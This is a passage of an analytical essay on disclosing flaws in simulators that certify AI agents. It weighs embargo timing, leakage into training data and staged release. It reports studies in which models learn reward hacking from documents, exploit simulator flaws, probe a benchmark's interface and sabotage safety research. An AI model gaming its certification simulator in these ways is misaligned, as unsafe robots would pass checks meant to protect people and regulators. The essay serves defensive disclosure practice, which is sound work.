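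The rates should be even higher for a simulator in constant use for training. Human researchers choose where to look and get bored, whereas training keeps trying actions and reinforces whatever scores well, as happened in the hide-and-seek game.

Agents also converge on the same parts of a simulator. Gaynor, in *Known unknowns*, argues that two researchers searching a whole web browser seldom find the same bug, but are much more likely to do so in the few places that every attacker has to get past. Gaynor's example is a security feature in Microsoft's Edge browser that nearly any attack would need to defeat. Collision detection plays a similar part in the warehouse simulator, because every agent that tries to move quickly between racks encounters it, whoever trains the agent.

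Suppose each training run has a 1 per cent chance of finding the contact flaw, and the companies using the simulator make a combined 20 runs a month. The chance that at least one agent finds the flaw during a 30-day embargo is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Over 90 days, with 60 runs, it is 45 per cent. If the chance per run is 5 per cent, the chances rise to 64 and 95 per cent.

Secrecy does not change how often agents rediscover a flaw on their own, because they learn from the simulator and not from the report. An embargo can only withhold the flaw from agents and developers who would not otherwise have found it. The higher the rate of rediscovery, the smaller that group is, and the stronger the case for a short deadline.

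Rediscovery is also harder to notice when an agent does it. A second researcher who finds a software flaw may well report it, and the vendor then knows that others are finding it. An agent that finds the contact flaw only delivers its loads a little faster. During the embargo, the companies that know about the flaw should therefore recount collisions from the recorded positions of each new agent. If any agent is passing through panels, continuing the embargo protects little.

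### Reporting schemes for AI flaws

Two proposals adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. Neither was written with world models in mind, although both could take in some of their flaws.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, pointed out that AI models are expected to make mistakes, so a single wrong answer is rarely worth reporting. In their example, the vendor of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one missed email, but a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is valuable. They defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would document these in an extended "model card", and an independent panel would settle disputes.

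The definition fits a learned simulator fairly well. One pedestrian who walks slightly too slowly is like the missed email, while a manoeuvre that makes every simulated pedestrian stop is like the recipe. The definition fits the warehouse simulator badly, because ordinary physics code isn't a machine-learning model. The documentation could also work against the finder. If it said that the simulator checks for contact every 10 milliseconds, the developer could argue that the missed collisions are within scope. The panel would help here, since a maintainer and a finder can disagree for months about whether a modelling error is a mistake or an acceptable simplification.

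*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a working form for reporting AI flaws and surveys 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. Only Google's form and that of the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software flaws that affect several vendors, include a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients need to know this to decide how urgently to act.

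FLARE-AI lets someone fill in one form and send it to many developers, coordinators and databases. Its definition of a flaw covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy through "use of the AI system". A regulator's simulator is separate from the AI system, but a fault in the simulator could allow a dangerous system into use. Such a fault fits more clearly under the form's definition of a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The person who found the warehouse flaw could therefore use the form to report it.

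The finder might still have trouble with the form. One question is whether "someone with bad intent" could use the flaw, which doesn't cover a robot that has learned, without any bad intent, to get past a contact check. The form also sends reports to the developers of whichever AI model the reporter names, but a simulator flaw affects every agent tested in that simulator. And Longpre and colleagues don't format reports for regulators, who may be the only people able to suspend a certificate.

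The companies' own policies leave a similar gap. Neither Anthropic's policy for flaws that Claude finds nor Project Zero's mentions world models or simulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers reports from outsiders about the company's own systems, focuses on software security and directs reports about model safety to a separate address. The existing rules would cover a memory bug in an open-source simulator but might not cover the simulator's failure to register a collision, which is the flaw that could get somebody hurt.

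A simulator's maintainer could close most of this gap with a short policy. The policy would need to give an address for reports, state that it covers prediction errors as well as security holes, set a deadline, and commit the maintainer to warning known certificate holders before releasing a fix.

### Do embargoes shelter slow maintainers?

The main objection to embargoes is that they let maintainers leave flaws unfixed without the public knowing. The usual answer is to set a disclosure deadline that the maintainer doesn't control. Project Zero's record supports this, since almost all the flaws it reported with a deadline were fixed, while some reported without one never were.

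But a deadline works only if the finder enforces it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, to give maintainers time for complex repairs. Anthropic had a 90-day deadline, but in mid-2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed it without publication, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws whose deadline had already expired. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but it also showed them that the deadline could move.

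Project Zero has been stricter, even with its own employer, Google. Its public list for early November shows six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's Android system or Pixel phones. The oldest two had gone unfixed for 231 days. A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix, but the list let anyone see which vendors were late.

Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, often before it has told the maintainer. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint and its date, which makes Anthropic's delays partly visible. Someone who finds a flaw in a world model could do the same, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing to an agent that read it.

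Strict deadlines also have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix its bugs before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors might give up if they couldn't meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that volunteer projects fixed all but one of the bugs the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, and the remaining one took 31. But experts prepared those reports carefully, and a volunteer who receives hundreds of weaker reports may not manage the same pace.

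The deadline works as a threat because publication embarrasses the maintainer. With world models, however, publication may also teach later agents how to pass the check, and a maintainer who knows that the finder worries about this may doubt that the finder will publish.

The finder can make the threat more credible by choosing a consequence other than full publication. If the maintainer has not acted by day 30, the finder could ask the regulator to suspend every certificate that depends on the affected versions, and publicly announce the request. The maintainer's customers would then demand a fix, and nobody would have to explain how a fork gets through a panel. This works only if a regulator or insurer is willing to act. For a simulator that nobody oversees, publication may be the only pressure available, and ruling it out in advance lets the maintainer take as long as it likes.

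## How published flaws reach agents trained later

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a slow maintainer, but the report may also reach the agents that the world model is meant to check. Developers may train a language model on the report, which gives agents built on that model information about the flaw. An agent with a search tool may find the report while it works. An agent may also discover the flaw by trial and error, without the report. An embargo delays the first two routes but has no effect on trial and error.

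A controller trained from scratch in a simulator learns only from what happens there, so it can't learn from text. But *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a paper on contact errors in simulated robot tests, describes a shift in robotics towards controllers built on vision-language models, which learn from large collections of text and images. The warehouse robot in this section uses one of these controllers.

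### Text in the training data

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on descriptions of bad behaviour makes it behave badly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of fictional documents, one about a Claude that often hacks its rewards and one about a Claude that never does. Neither set demonstrated a hack. They then continued training several pretrained models, each on one of the sets, and gave them tasks that offered an opportunity to cheat.

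In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent and the second lowered it to 2.9. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

A coding test more closely resembled the case of an agent that knows about a flaw. The researchers showed Haiku the program that would grade its answers, including comments that pointed out a weakness. After training on the documents about a cheating Claude, the model tried to exploit the weakness in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents. Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced these attempts to zero or close to zero.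 Some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

These results are only an analogy for flaw reports, because the documents described Claude's character rather than a fault in a particular simulator, and there were many of them. The set about a cheating Claude contained 149.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of training. A 1,500-token flaw report is about one forty-thousandth of those 59 million tokens.

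A follow-up experiment is more worrying for certification. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after further training and trained them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on text about Claude cheating showed much more reward-seeking than the rest. So a model can pass its tests after post-training and still learn reward-seeking more readily when it is trained in a flawed simulator.

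*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* summarises a later Anthropic study in which researchers deliberately combined text and practice. They mixed documents describing specific cheats into ordinary pretraining text, at 1 per cent of the total, then trained the model in real coding environments where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. This is closer to what a flaw report might do, because the documents described particular exploits, but one report would make up far less than 1 per cent of a training mix.

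Published research can affect a model even when nobody deliberately adds it to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the Anthropic researchers as seeing evidence, in some of their tests, that earlier alignment papers about models deceiving their trainers had influenced the model's behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

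An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) suggests that describing a flaw in the right tone may not make a flaw report harmless. Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then let it learn to cheat on coding problems. They hoped the documents would stop the cheating from spreading into wider misconduct, but it spread anyway.

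### What models remember about simulators

All the experiments above used language models that wrote text or code. The closest evidence about simulators comes from video games, which are simulated worlds with extensive public documentation.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) asked leading models how to progress through two official Pokémon games and two fan-made ones. The models recalled the steps of the official games almost perfectly, but fewer than 30 per cent of the steps in the fan-made games. On the first frame of the official Pokémon Red, an agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash planned to trigger a scene it had not yet seen. Within 100 rounds of play, it had obtained its first creature, won a battle and reached the next city. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, the same agent never left the starting town.

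So text about a simulated world can change what an agent does there, at least when there is a lot of text. But the questions covered the games' ordinary rules, not their glitches.

A model that remembers a game doesn't necessarily play it better. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a completed run of Pokémon and asked them to shorten it, then did the same with Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that few people have written about. No model shortened the Pokémon run by more than 1 per cent, while the two best shortened the Tuxemon run by 6.9 and 5.9 per cent. However, four of the ten never produced a Tuxemon run that reached the goal. The models' rankings on the two games were almost unrelated.

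Tests on older models found patchier memory. In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini answered fewer than 20 per cent of navigation questions correctly for each of 11 text adventures, including Zork. *FlashAdventure* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o had specific knowledge of a game but failed to use it. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a few models could partly restore the order of shuffled frames from Super Mario Bros., but this did not predict how well they played.

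None of these tests measured the effect of reporting a single glitch. A direct test would compare how quickly agents begin to use two glitches that are equally useful and equally hard to find, only one of which has been documented.

### Text found during the work

An agent that can search can find a published flaw without waiting to be trained on it. The closest example in a simulator is an accidental leak in *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments to work out what causes what in a simulated world. The software revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents based on the 13 affected models repeated it in their final reports, at rates from 20 to 62 per cent. One agent worked out from a single field name that conditions would change partway through, which it was supposed to learn from data. The strongest coding agent often probed the simulator's interface instead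 of doing the experiments.

That text came from the simulator itself, but an agent with web access could find a public report just as easily. This may have happened with the false Collatz proof, because the bug report that Kumar's AI model may have seen was too recent to be in its training data.

Written advice can also fail to help. *GameBoyWorlds* tested agents with notes on each game's mechanics, which another model had written after exploring the games. With the notes, the average share of tasks completed rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent. It rose from 72 to 88 per cent in one Bomberman game and fell sharply in several others. A flaw report would be more precise than these notes, so it might help an agent more.

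A robot carrying loads has little reason to search the web, but a coding agent that designs the robot's training might. The company can cut off web access for both during training and certification. This blocks search with fewer drawbacks than an embargo, and it still works after a flaw is published.

### Trial and error

Evidence from real simulators is strongest for trial and error. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for better solar-panel shapes in which a language model proposed designs and an optics simulator scored them. The early winners scored extremely high but broke the laws of physics. Some had floating tiers, and others exploited the simulator's coarse steps, much as the warehouse robot does. As new exploits appeared, the researchers repeatedly reviewed the winning designs, patched the simulator or the scoring,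 and reran the search.

An agent may need very little prompting to exploit flaws in a simulation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to examine a simulated environment and write policies that would cheat in it, produced five different attacks with no further guidance. The attacks were easier because the policies had direct access to the running simulation. Similar abilities are also useful for testing games. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe an agent at Riot Games that completed long tasks in a role-playing game it had never seen, without a walkthrough, and filed bug tickets for the difficulties it met.

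Repeated attempts can help an agent far more than documentation. Fujinuma and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a slow run of SuperTux, another game with little written about it. When the model could submit only one attempt per turn, its best run took 9,428 frames. When it could test up to 200 versions per turn, its best run took 1,847 frames, within 7 per cent of the human record.

Published text can also add to trial and error by leading an agent to try an exploit, which has to happen at least once before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this in language models that learn from an AI judge. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, used any of 14 known families of tricks. But the training method rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, an answer that uses a trick to fool the judge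 may be the only one to earn any reward, so training strongly favours it.

Suppose that reading about a trick makes a model ten times as likely to try it in any given answer. The chance of at least one attempt in the first 1,000 answers would rise from 10 to 66 per cent. Over 100,000 answers, the model would almost certainly try the trick whether or not it had read about it, so reading about it would only make the first attempt come sooner.

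Publishing a flaw adds most to the danger when the flaw is hard to find by chance. An agent can easily stumble upon the contact flaw in the warehouse simulator, but is unlikely to find one that requires ten particular moves in a row. If it has a one-in-ten chance of making each move, it will complete the sequence on average once in 10 billion attempts, whereas it could learn the sequence from a short paragraph. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a Super Mario Bros. glitch that a player discovered 40 years after the game's release.

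General knowledge can also lead an agent to flaws that nobody has described. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack by rewarding it for what a language model rated as progress. The agent reached its goal in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts, but it did this by exploiting a flaw in the success check that no earlier method had found. The researchers suspect that the language model's knowledge led the agent to explore more deeply.

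### The oss-security exchange

People who handle software flaws have already debated how quickly language models could spread confidential details. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, opened the discussion with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He posted it on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. His colleagues were using AI services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo, and he believed that the companies running those services trained their models on users' prompts. He asked whether embargoed details could reach other users that way, and how soon. He was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

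Greg Dahlman (2026) thought training was too slow to be the main worry, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for the problem to matter much. He was more concerned about careless AI tools, such as a coding assistant that could read a developer's files without permission. He also objected to treating all AI discoveries alike, since anyone can repeat a search that runs on a small desktop computer but few can repeat one that costs tens of thousands of dollars. He argued that ending embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without getting flaws fixed.

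Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) disagreed. He considered parallel discovery the biggest risk, because a model that finds a bug for a defender will find it for an attacker too, and he advised treating flaws found by language models as already public. He thought maintainers could safely use a model on their own machines but should assume that using a cloud service breaks the embargo, partly because attackers would have much to gain by breaking into the service.

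Willy Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while maintainers wait. He had already begun releasing fixes promptly and leaving unnecessary details out of their descriptions. He added that an attacker doesn't need the best model, because running a small one several times may be enough. Allard (2026) replied that embargoes had always been a poor idea.

The six-month figure comes from Stanley's summary the next day. He said colleagues had told him privately that new data took "on the order of 6 months" to get into public models, twice his projects' maximum embargo of 90 days. They also said that some business contracts forbid training on customers' prompts, and that finding flaws with these services is slow and expensive. Stanley doubted that the lag was the same everywhere or would stay that long.

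He also set out the case for going public at once. His teams had so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident, and more people could help if reports were public. He didn't change the policy, but said he would keep urging colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared AI services.

In the following weeks, opinion seems to have shifted toward Stanley's inclination to drop embargoes for such flaws. In May, Coopersmith (2026) listed the Linux kernel and three DNS servers, programs that look up internet addresses, among the projects whose maintainers seemed to agree with him. Bachmeyer recalled that Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, had seen several people independently report the same issue.

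Six months is therefore a second-hand estimate from unnamed colleagues. The Anthropic researchers' remark about earlier alignment papers provides a rough check. One of the papers they named appeared in December 2024, and their own study appeared in November 2025. If that paper influenced the model, it did so within 11 months.

With a lag of 180 days and an embargo of 90 days, a leaked prompt about a software flaw would not resurface in a new model until the flaw was public and most users had the patch. This timing is less reassuring for world models, because people may rely on a certificate long after the embargo ends.

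### The timing for the warehouse robot

Suppose someone finds the contact flaw on day 0, and the maintainer repairs the simulator on day 20. One company runs a private copy with the old 10-millisecond step. It keeps testing new versions of its robots in that copy and adding them to its certificate until day 400, when a regulator withdraws the certificate, the last affected one still in force.

The finder publishes the report on day 90. With a training lag of 180 days, the first model trained on it comes out on day 270. For the next 130 days, the company could be testing robots that learned about the flaw in training, using a simulator that can't detect it. An agent with search could use the report as soon as it appears, so its window is 310 days.

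The table shows how the publication date changes these periods. The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance per year that someone else finds the flaw, the top of the range in the 2017 studies of software. Over 400 days, the chance is 1 − 0.8^(400/365), or about 22 per cent.

| Published on | Days with the flaw in weights, 180-day lag | The same, 90-day lag | Days open to search | Chance of independent discovery before publication |
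|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 220 | 310 | 400 | 0% |
| Day 30 | 190 | 280 | 370 | 2% |
| Day 90 | 130 | 220 | 310 | 5% |
| Day 220 | 0 | 90 | 180 | 13% |
| Day 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

If the finder waits until day 400, no agent can learn the flaw from the report while the certificate is in force. The finder could publish on day 220 if the agents have no access to search and the lag is still 180 days. If the lag has shortened to 90 days, agents could know about the flaw for the certificate's last 90 days.

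The long embargo looks worthwhile here because there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. That chance depends entirely on how likely each training run is assumed to be to find the flaw. At 20 runs a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does so by day 400 is about 93 per cent. If each run has a 0.1 per cent chance, the result is 23 per cent, close to the figure in the table. A long embargo therefore makes sense only for flaws that are rarely found in training.

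### When the embargo should end

For such flaws, the embargo should end when the last affected certificate has been withdrawn or re-verified. In the example, that is 380 days after the maintainer fixed the code. Software policies that count from the release of a patch would end the embargo far too early.

Publication needs to be delayed only for certificates that can cover new or retrained agents, or agents with a search tool. A robot whose weights no longer change can't learn from a report published after its training, so if it also has no search tool, publication doesn't make it more dangerous. A certificate that limits robots to 1 m/s also needn't delay publication, because the simulator misses no contacts at or below that speed.

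Withdrawing the certificates sooner is better than extending the embargo. If the regulator had withdrawn the last certificate by day 90, the finder could have published on schedule without giving any agent an advantage in certification. Early withdrawal also protects people from agents that found the flaw by trial and error, which an embargo cannot do.

### What weakens the rule

The maintainer's patch may reveal the flaw first. If the repair appears in a public code repository on day 20, an agent could find it by searching from that day on, and a model trained on that code could come out on day 200. The company in the example would then be exposed for 380 days through search and 200 days through training, even if the finder never published anything. A public issue tracker can also reveal the flaw, especially if maintainers make reports public as soon as they arrive. Tarreau's habit of leaving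 details out of patch descriptions would help only a little, because the code change stays public.

The flaw could also leak through the maintainer's own AI tools. If a developer pastes the flaw report into a cloud service on day 10 and the provider trains on it, information about the flaw could be in a new model by day 190, 80 days earlier than in the original example.

The last certificate may also never be found, and one forgotten private copy of the simulator could postpone publication forever. The finder therefore needs a final date, after which the report comes out regardless. A long embargo is likely to leak. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret each month, a group of 50 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping it for 400 days, while a group of five has about a 50 per cent chance. Only those who repair or re-verify something should therefore get the full explanation.

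Even after no certificate depends on a flaw, a published report of it may help an agent find new ones. An agent that reads that one simulator missed contacts between time steps could look for the same mistake in every simulator that moves in steps. OpenAI's models found their three routes to a false proof in Lean within weeks of the July bug's repair, although there is no evidence that the published description of that bug helped them.

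Some people would respond by publishing less about AI risks in general. A forum post about Hu and colleagues' results, *consider keeping your threat models private*, argues that public descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those outcomes more likely. This is a weak reason to keep a single flaw report secret permanently, because Hu and colleagues needed tens of millions of tokens to produce their effect. Programmers have also long written about missed collisions in games and physics engines, so a new report adds little to what models have already learned about that kind of error. The report does identify the simulator, the affected versions and the speed above which the error occurs, but these details help an agent cheat only while someone still issues or extends certificates with those versions. Testers can use the same details to check other simulators, and they need them before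 the next agent starts training.

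## Releasing a flaw report in stages

Testers need the details of a flaw early, while an agent in training should get them as late as possible. A finder can do both by splitting the report and giving each part to a different audience on a different date.

### What each part gives away

The table divides the warehouse report into five parts, roughly in order of how much each would help an agent cheat.

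| Part | A relying party could | An outside checker could | An agent, or its developer, could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A flaw exists in versions 3.1 to 3.6 | Find out whether its certificate used them and refuse new ones that do | Confirm that the versions exist, but not the flaw | Learn that this simulator is worth searching |
| 2. Robots look safer than they are, and the true collision bound is 2 to 5,000 times the certified one | Decide whether to restrict the robots or stop them | Ask for the calculation | Learn that a search would pay |
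| 3. The certificates affected | Look for its own certificate or a client's | Ask each holder what it has done | Learn which certificates are easy to get |
| 4. With 10-millisecond steps, a 2 cm fork can pass through a panel above 2 m/s | Cap speeds instead of stopping the robots | Build a test | Aim for the flaw directly |
| 5. A script that drives a fork at a panel | Test private copies of the simulator | Confirm the flaw in seconds | Copy the script |

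How much part 5 adds to part 4 depends on the flaw. An engineer could write the fork test from the one sentence in part 4, so withholding the script achieves little. But if a flaw takes ten particular moves to trigger, the finder can tell testers which component is faulty, and an agent that learns this would still have to do most of the work of figuring out how to trigger it.

The list of certificates can reveal the trigger. If every robot on the list can meet another object at more than 2 m/s, and no robot left off it can, a reader can work out the threshold. The list should therefore go to the certificate holders first, and to the public only after they have restricted their robots.

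Anthropic already discloses software flaws in stages, beginning with the cryptographic fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it adds the severity and date of discovery after telling the maintainer. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Google's Project Zero names the product within about a week.

An early notice of a flaw in a world model needs to name the model, because otherwise nobody can check whether a certificate relied on it. Willis defends early notice by arguing that the mere existence of a software flaw should not surprise or alarm anyone. This argument is weaker for a simulator that has never had a public flaw report, so the first notices may attract more attention than they deserve.

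### Fixing the date and content with a hash

A finder who holds back the details can use a fingerprint of the report to prove later what it contained. The fingerprint is made by a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma changes the whole string, and the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess the text and check whether its hash matches.

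Someone could guess the hidden text if it is short. Suppose the finder hashed a single sentence naming a simulator, a range of versions, a type of error and a speed. With 50 simulators, 100 ranges, 100 types of error and 100 speeds, there are 50 million possible sentences, which a laptop could hash in about a minute. To prevent this, the finder adds a "salt", a long random number, to the text before hashing and later reveals the salt with the text. A 128-bit salt multiplies the number of possible guesses by about 3 × 10³⁸.

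In November 2026, Anthropic was about to publish research on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Someone who knew about the main paper posted a hash of its title but did not add a salt, which is secret random data that keeps others from checking guesses against the hash. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum* (2026) attributes the hash to the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, while thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes it to Charles Hoskinson and dates it to 29 November. The next morning, the security researcher Michael Debono posted a title that produced the same hash. Debono may have guessed the title or heard it from someone, but without a salt, anyone could confirm that it was right. Little harm followed, because the paper came out that evening.

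A hash shows only that the finder had a certain text, and the text may be wrong. A dishonest finder could hash 100 contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To guard against this, Anthropic has a rule against removing hashes from its public ledger, so readers can count the ones it hasn't explained. The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. Its dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A finder who may need to prove a date should post the hash somewhere they don't control, such as a public mailing list.

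### Proving in zero knowledge that a flaw exists

A zero-knowledge proof, unlike a hash, can show that the hidden claim is true. In spring 2026 Google's quantum researchers used one to announce a better way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says the aim was to let others verify the result without giving attackers a roadmap.

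Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the method. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret quantum circuit, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any output is wrong, and counts the operations and quantum bits (qubits) the circuit uses. The proof shows only that the program ran to the end on some circuit within the stated limits.

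The finder of the contact flaw could do something similar. The public program would contain simulator version 3.6 and a separate geometric check, and the secret input would be a robot's movements. The proof would show that some permitted movement makes a fork cross a panel without the simulator recording contact. Generating such proofs takes a lot of computation because the system has to prove every step the program runs, but this one would need to cover only two time steps.

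That statement mentions forks, panels and missed contacts, so it reveals most of the secret. The finder would do better to publish ten physical rules, such as "solid objects never pass through each other" and "a free object never gains energy", and prove that the simulator breaks at least one of them. Relying parties also learn less from this vaguer proof, and can't tell from it whether the broken rule matters to their certificate. For a modelling error, such a proof is impossible without trustworthy measurements from the real world.

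The program inside the proof can also have flaws. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits produced a forged proof that passed Google's check. It appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and 8.3 million operations, compared with Google's best figures of 1,175 and 17 million. It also reported no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations, although the circuit used nearly 6 million. The forgery relied on two bugs in Google's simulator. One let operations with an invalid code go uncounted, and the other let a circuit erase a qubit by using it as both input and output, which quantum mechanics forbids. Both flaws were non-conservative, and they voided the certificate that depended on the simulator. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims still stood.

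*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that researchers matched and beat the hidden circuit designs within two months. A proof that something is possible, with figures, gives rivals a target and a reason to keep trying. Proof of a simulator flaw could likewise lead an agent's developer to keep looking for it.

### Showing everything to a few named people

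Auditors who see the whole report can vouch for it in words that relying parties understand. Anthropic tried this with its lattice papers. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* says the company gave the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 cryptographers, announced that against current standards the attack would take more computation than known attacks.

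So readers had an independent verdict along with the papers, but the two weeks before were chaotic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that the review group's launch added to the rumours. An Anthropic engineer had posted a link to the group's website, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Some readers took the group's existence as a sign that something terrible was coming. A panel for world-model flaws should therefore be set up and publishing routine reports well before anyone needs it to report a serious flaw.

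### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

On 5 December, five days after the lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a more serious finding and released much less of it. They said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose.

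In the table's terms, this is half of part 1, because it reveals that a flaw exists but not where. It was still useful, because one remedy covers every algorithm that might be affected. The companies said that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses, and urged everyone to switch. A bank can follow that advice without knowing which of its older algorithms is weak. The warehouse equivalent would be "recertify on version 3.7", which operators could do only after that version was released.

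Outsiders could not check the claim and had to rely on officials. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as confirming that the discovery is "new" and "valid". How much an outsider needs to see depends on the finding. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that when an attack fully breaks a system in a few hours, the finder can share the code and let anyone watch it recover keys. Subtle speed-ups take experts much longer to verify. The contact flaw is easy to demonstrate, so its finder has less reason to ask outsiders to accept it on trust.

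The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. It also notes that the first official warnings, on 2 December, were inconsistent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "a significant threat" in its own notice, while a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Readers who have no details judge the danger from the wording, so everyone who announces a withheld flaw should use the same text.

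Critics had already attacked Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers, which the companies say are unrelated. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Kobeissi asks why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders to reassure people about cryptocurrencies. But reassurance also helps attackers, because each denial leaves them fewer places to look for the flaw. Visible precautions can narrow the search too. thezvi records that on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The companies have not said whether it is affected, but an attacker could take the move as a sign that it is.

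In their defence, the companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that other laboratories will make similar discoveries whether or not American ones slow down. Two days before the statement, Knodel argued more generally that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. thezvi writes that people who dismissed the affair because the lattice result was harmless turned out to be wrong.

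This is a good defence of withholding the methods, but it doesn't explain why the statement included no hash and no date for fuller publication, which left the public nothing to check later. If each company had posted a salted hash of its findings, attackers would have learned nothing, and readers could later have confirmed what each company knew by 5 December. The companies could also have named outside reviewers, as Anthropic had done in November through the review group.

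One measure in the statement applies directly to world models. Both companies are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models won't help anyone develop new attacks. Withholding a paper achieves little if customers can get the same information from the model that wrote it.

### Keeping published details out of training data

Once the trigger is public, the finder can still try to keep it out of later models. The usual tools are canary strings, crawler exclusions, login walls and filters on training data.

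A canary string marks a document so that developers can find it and remove it before training. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put one in its files. *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (Jozdien, 2024) showed that the base version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still reproduce the string. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These models may have learned the string from pages that discuss it rather than from the tests, but either way the developers had not removed every document containing it.

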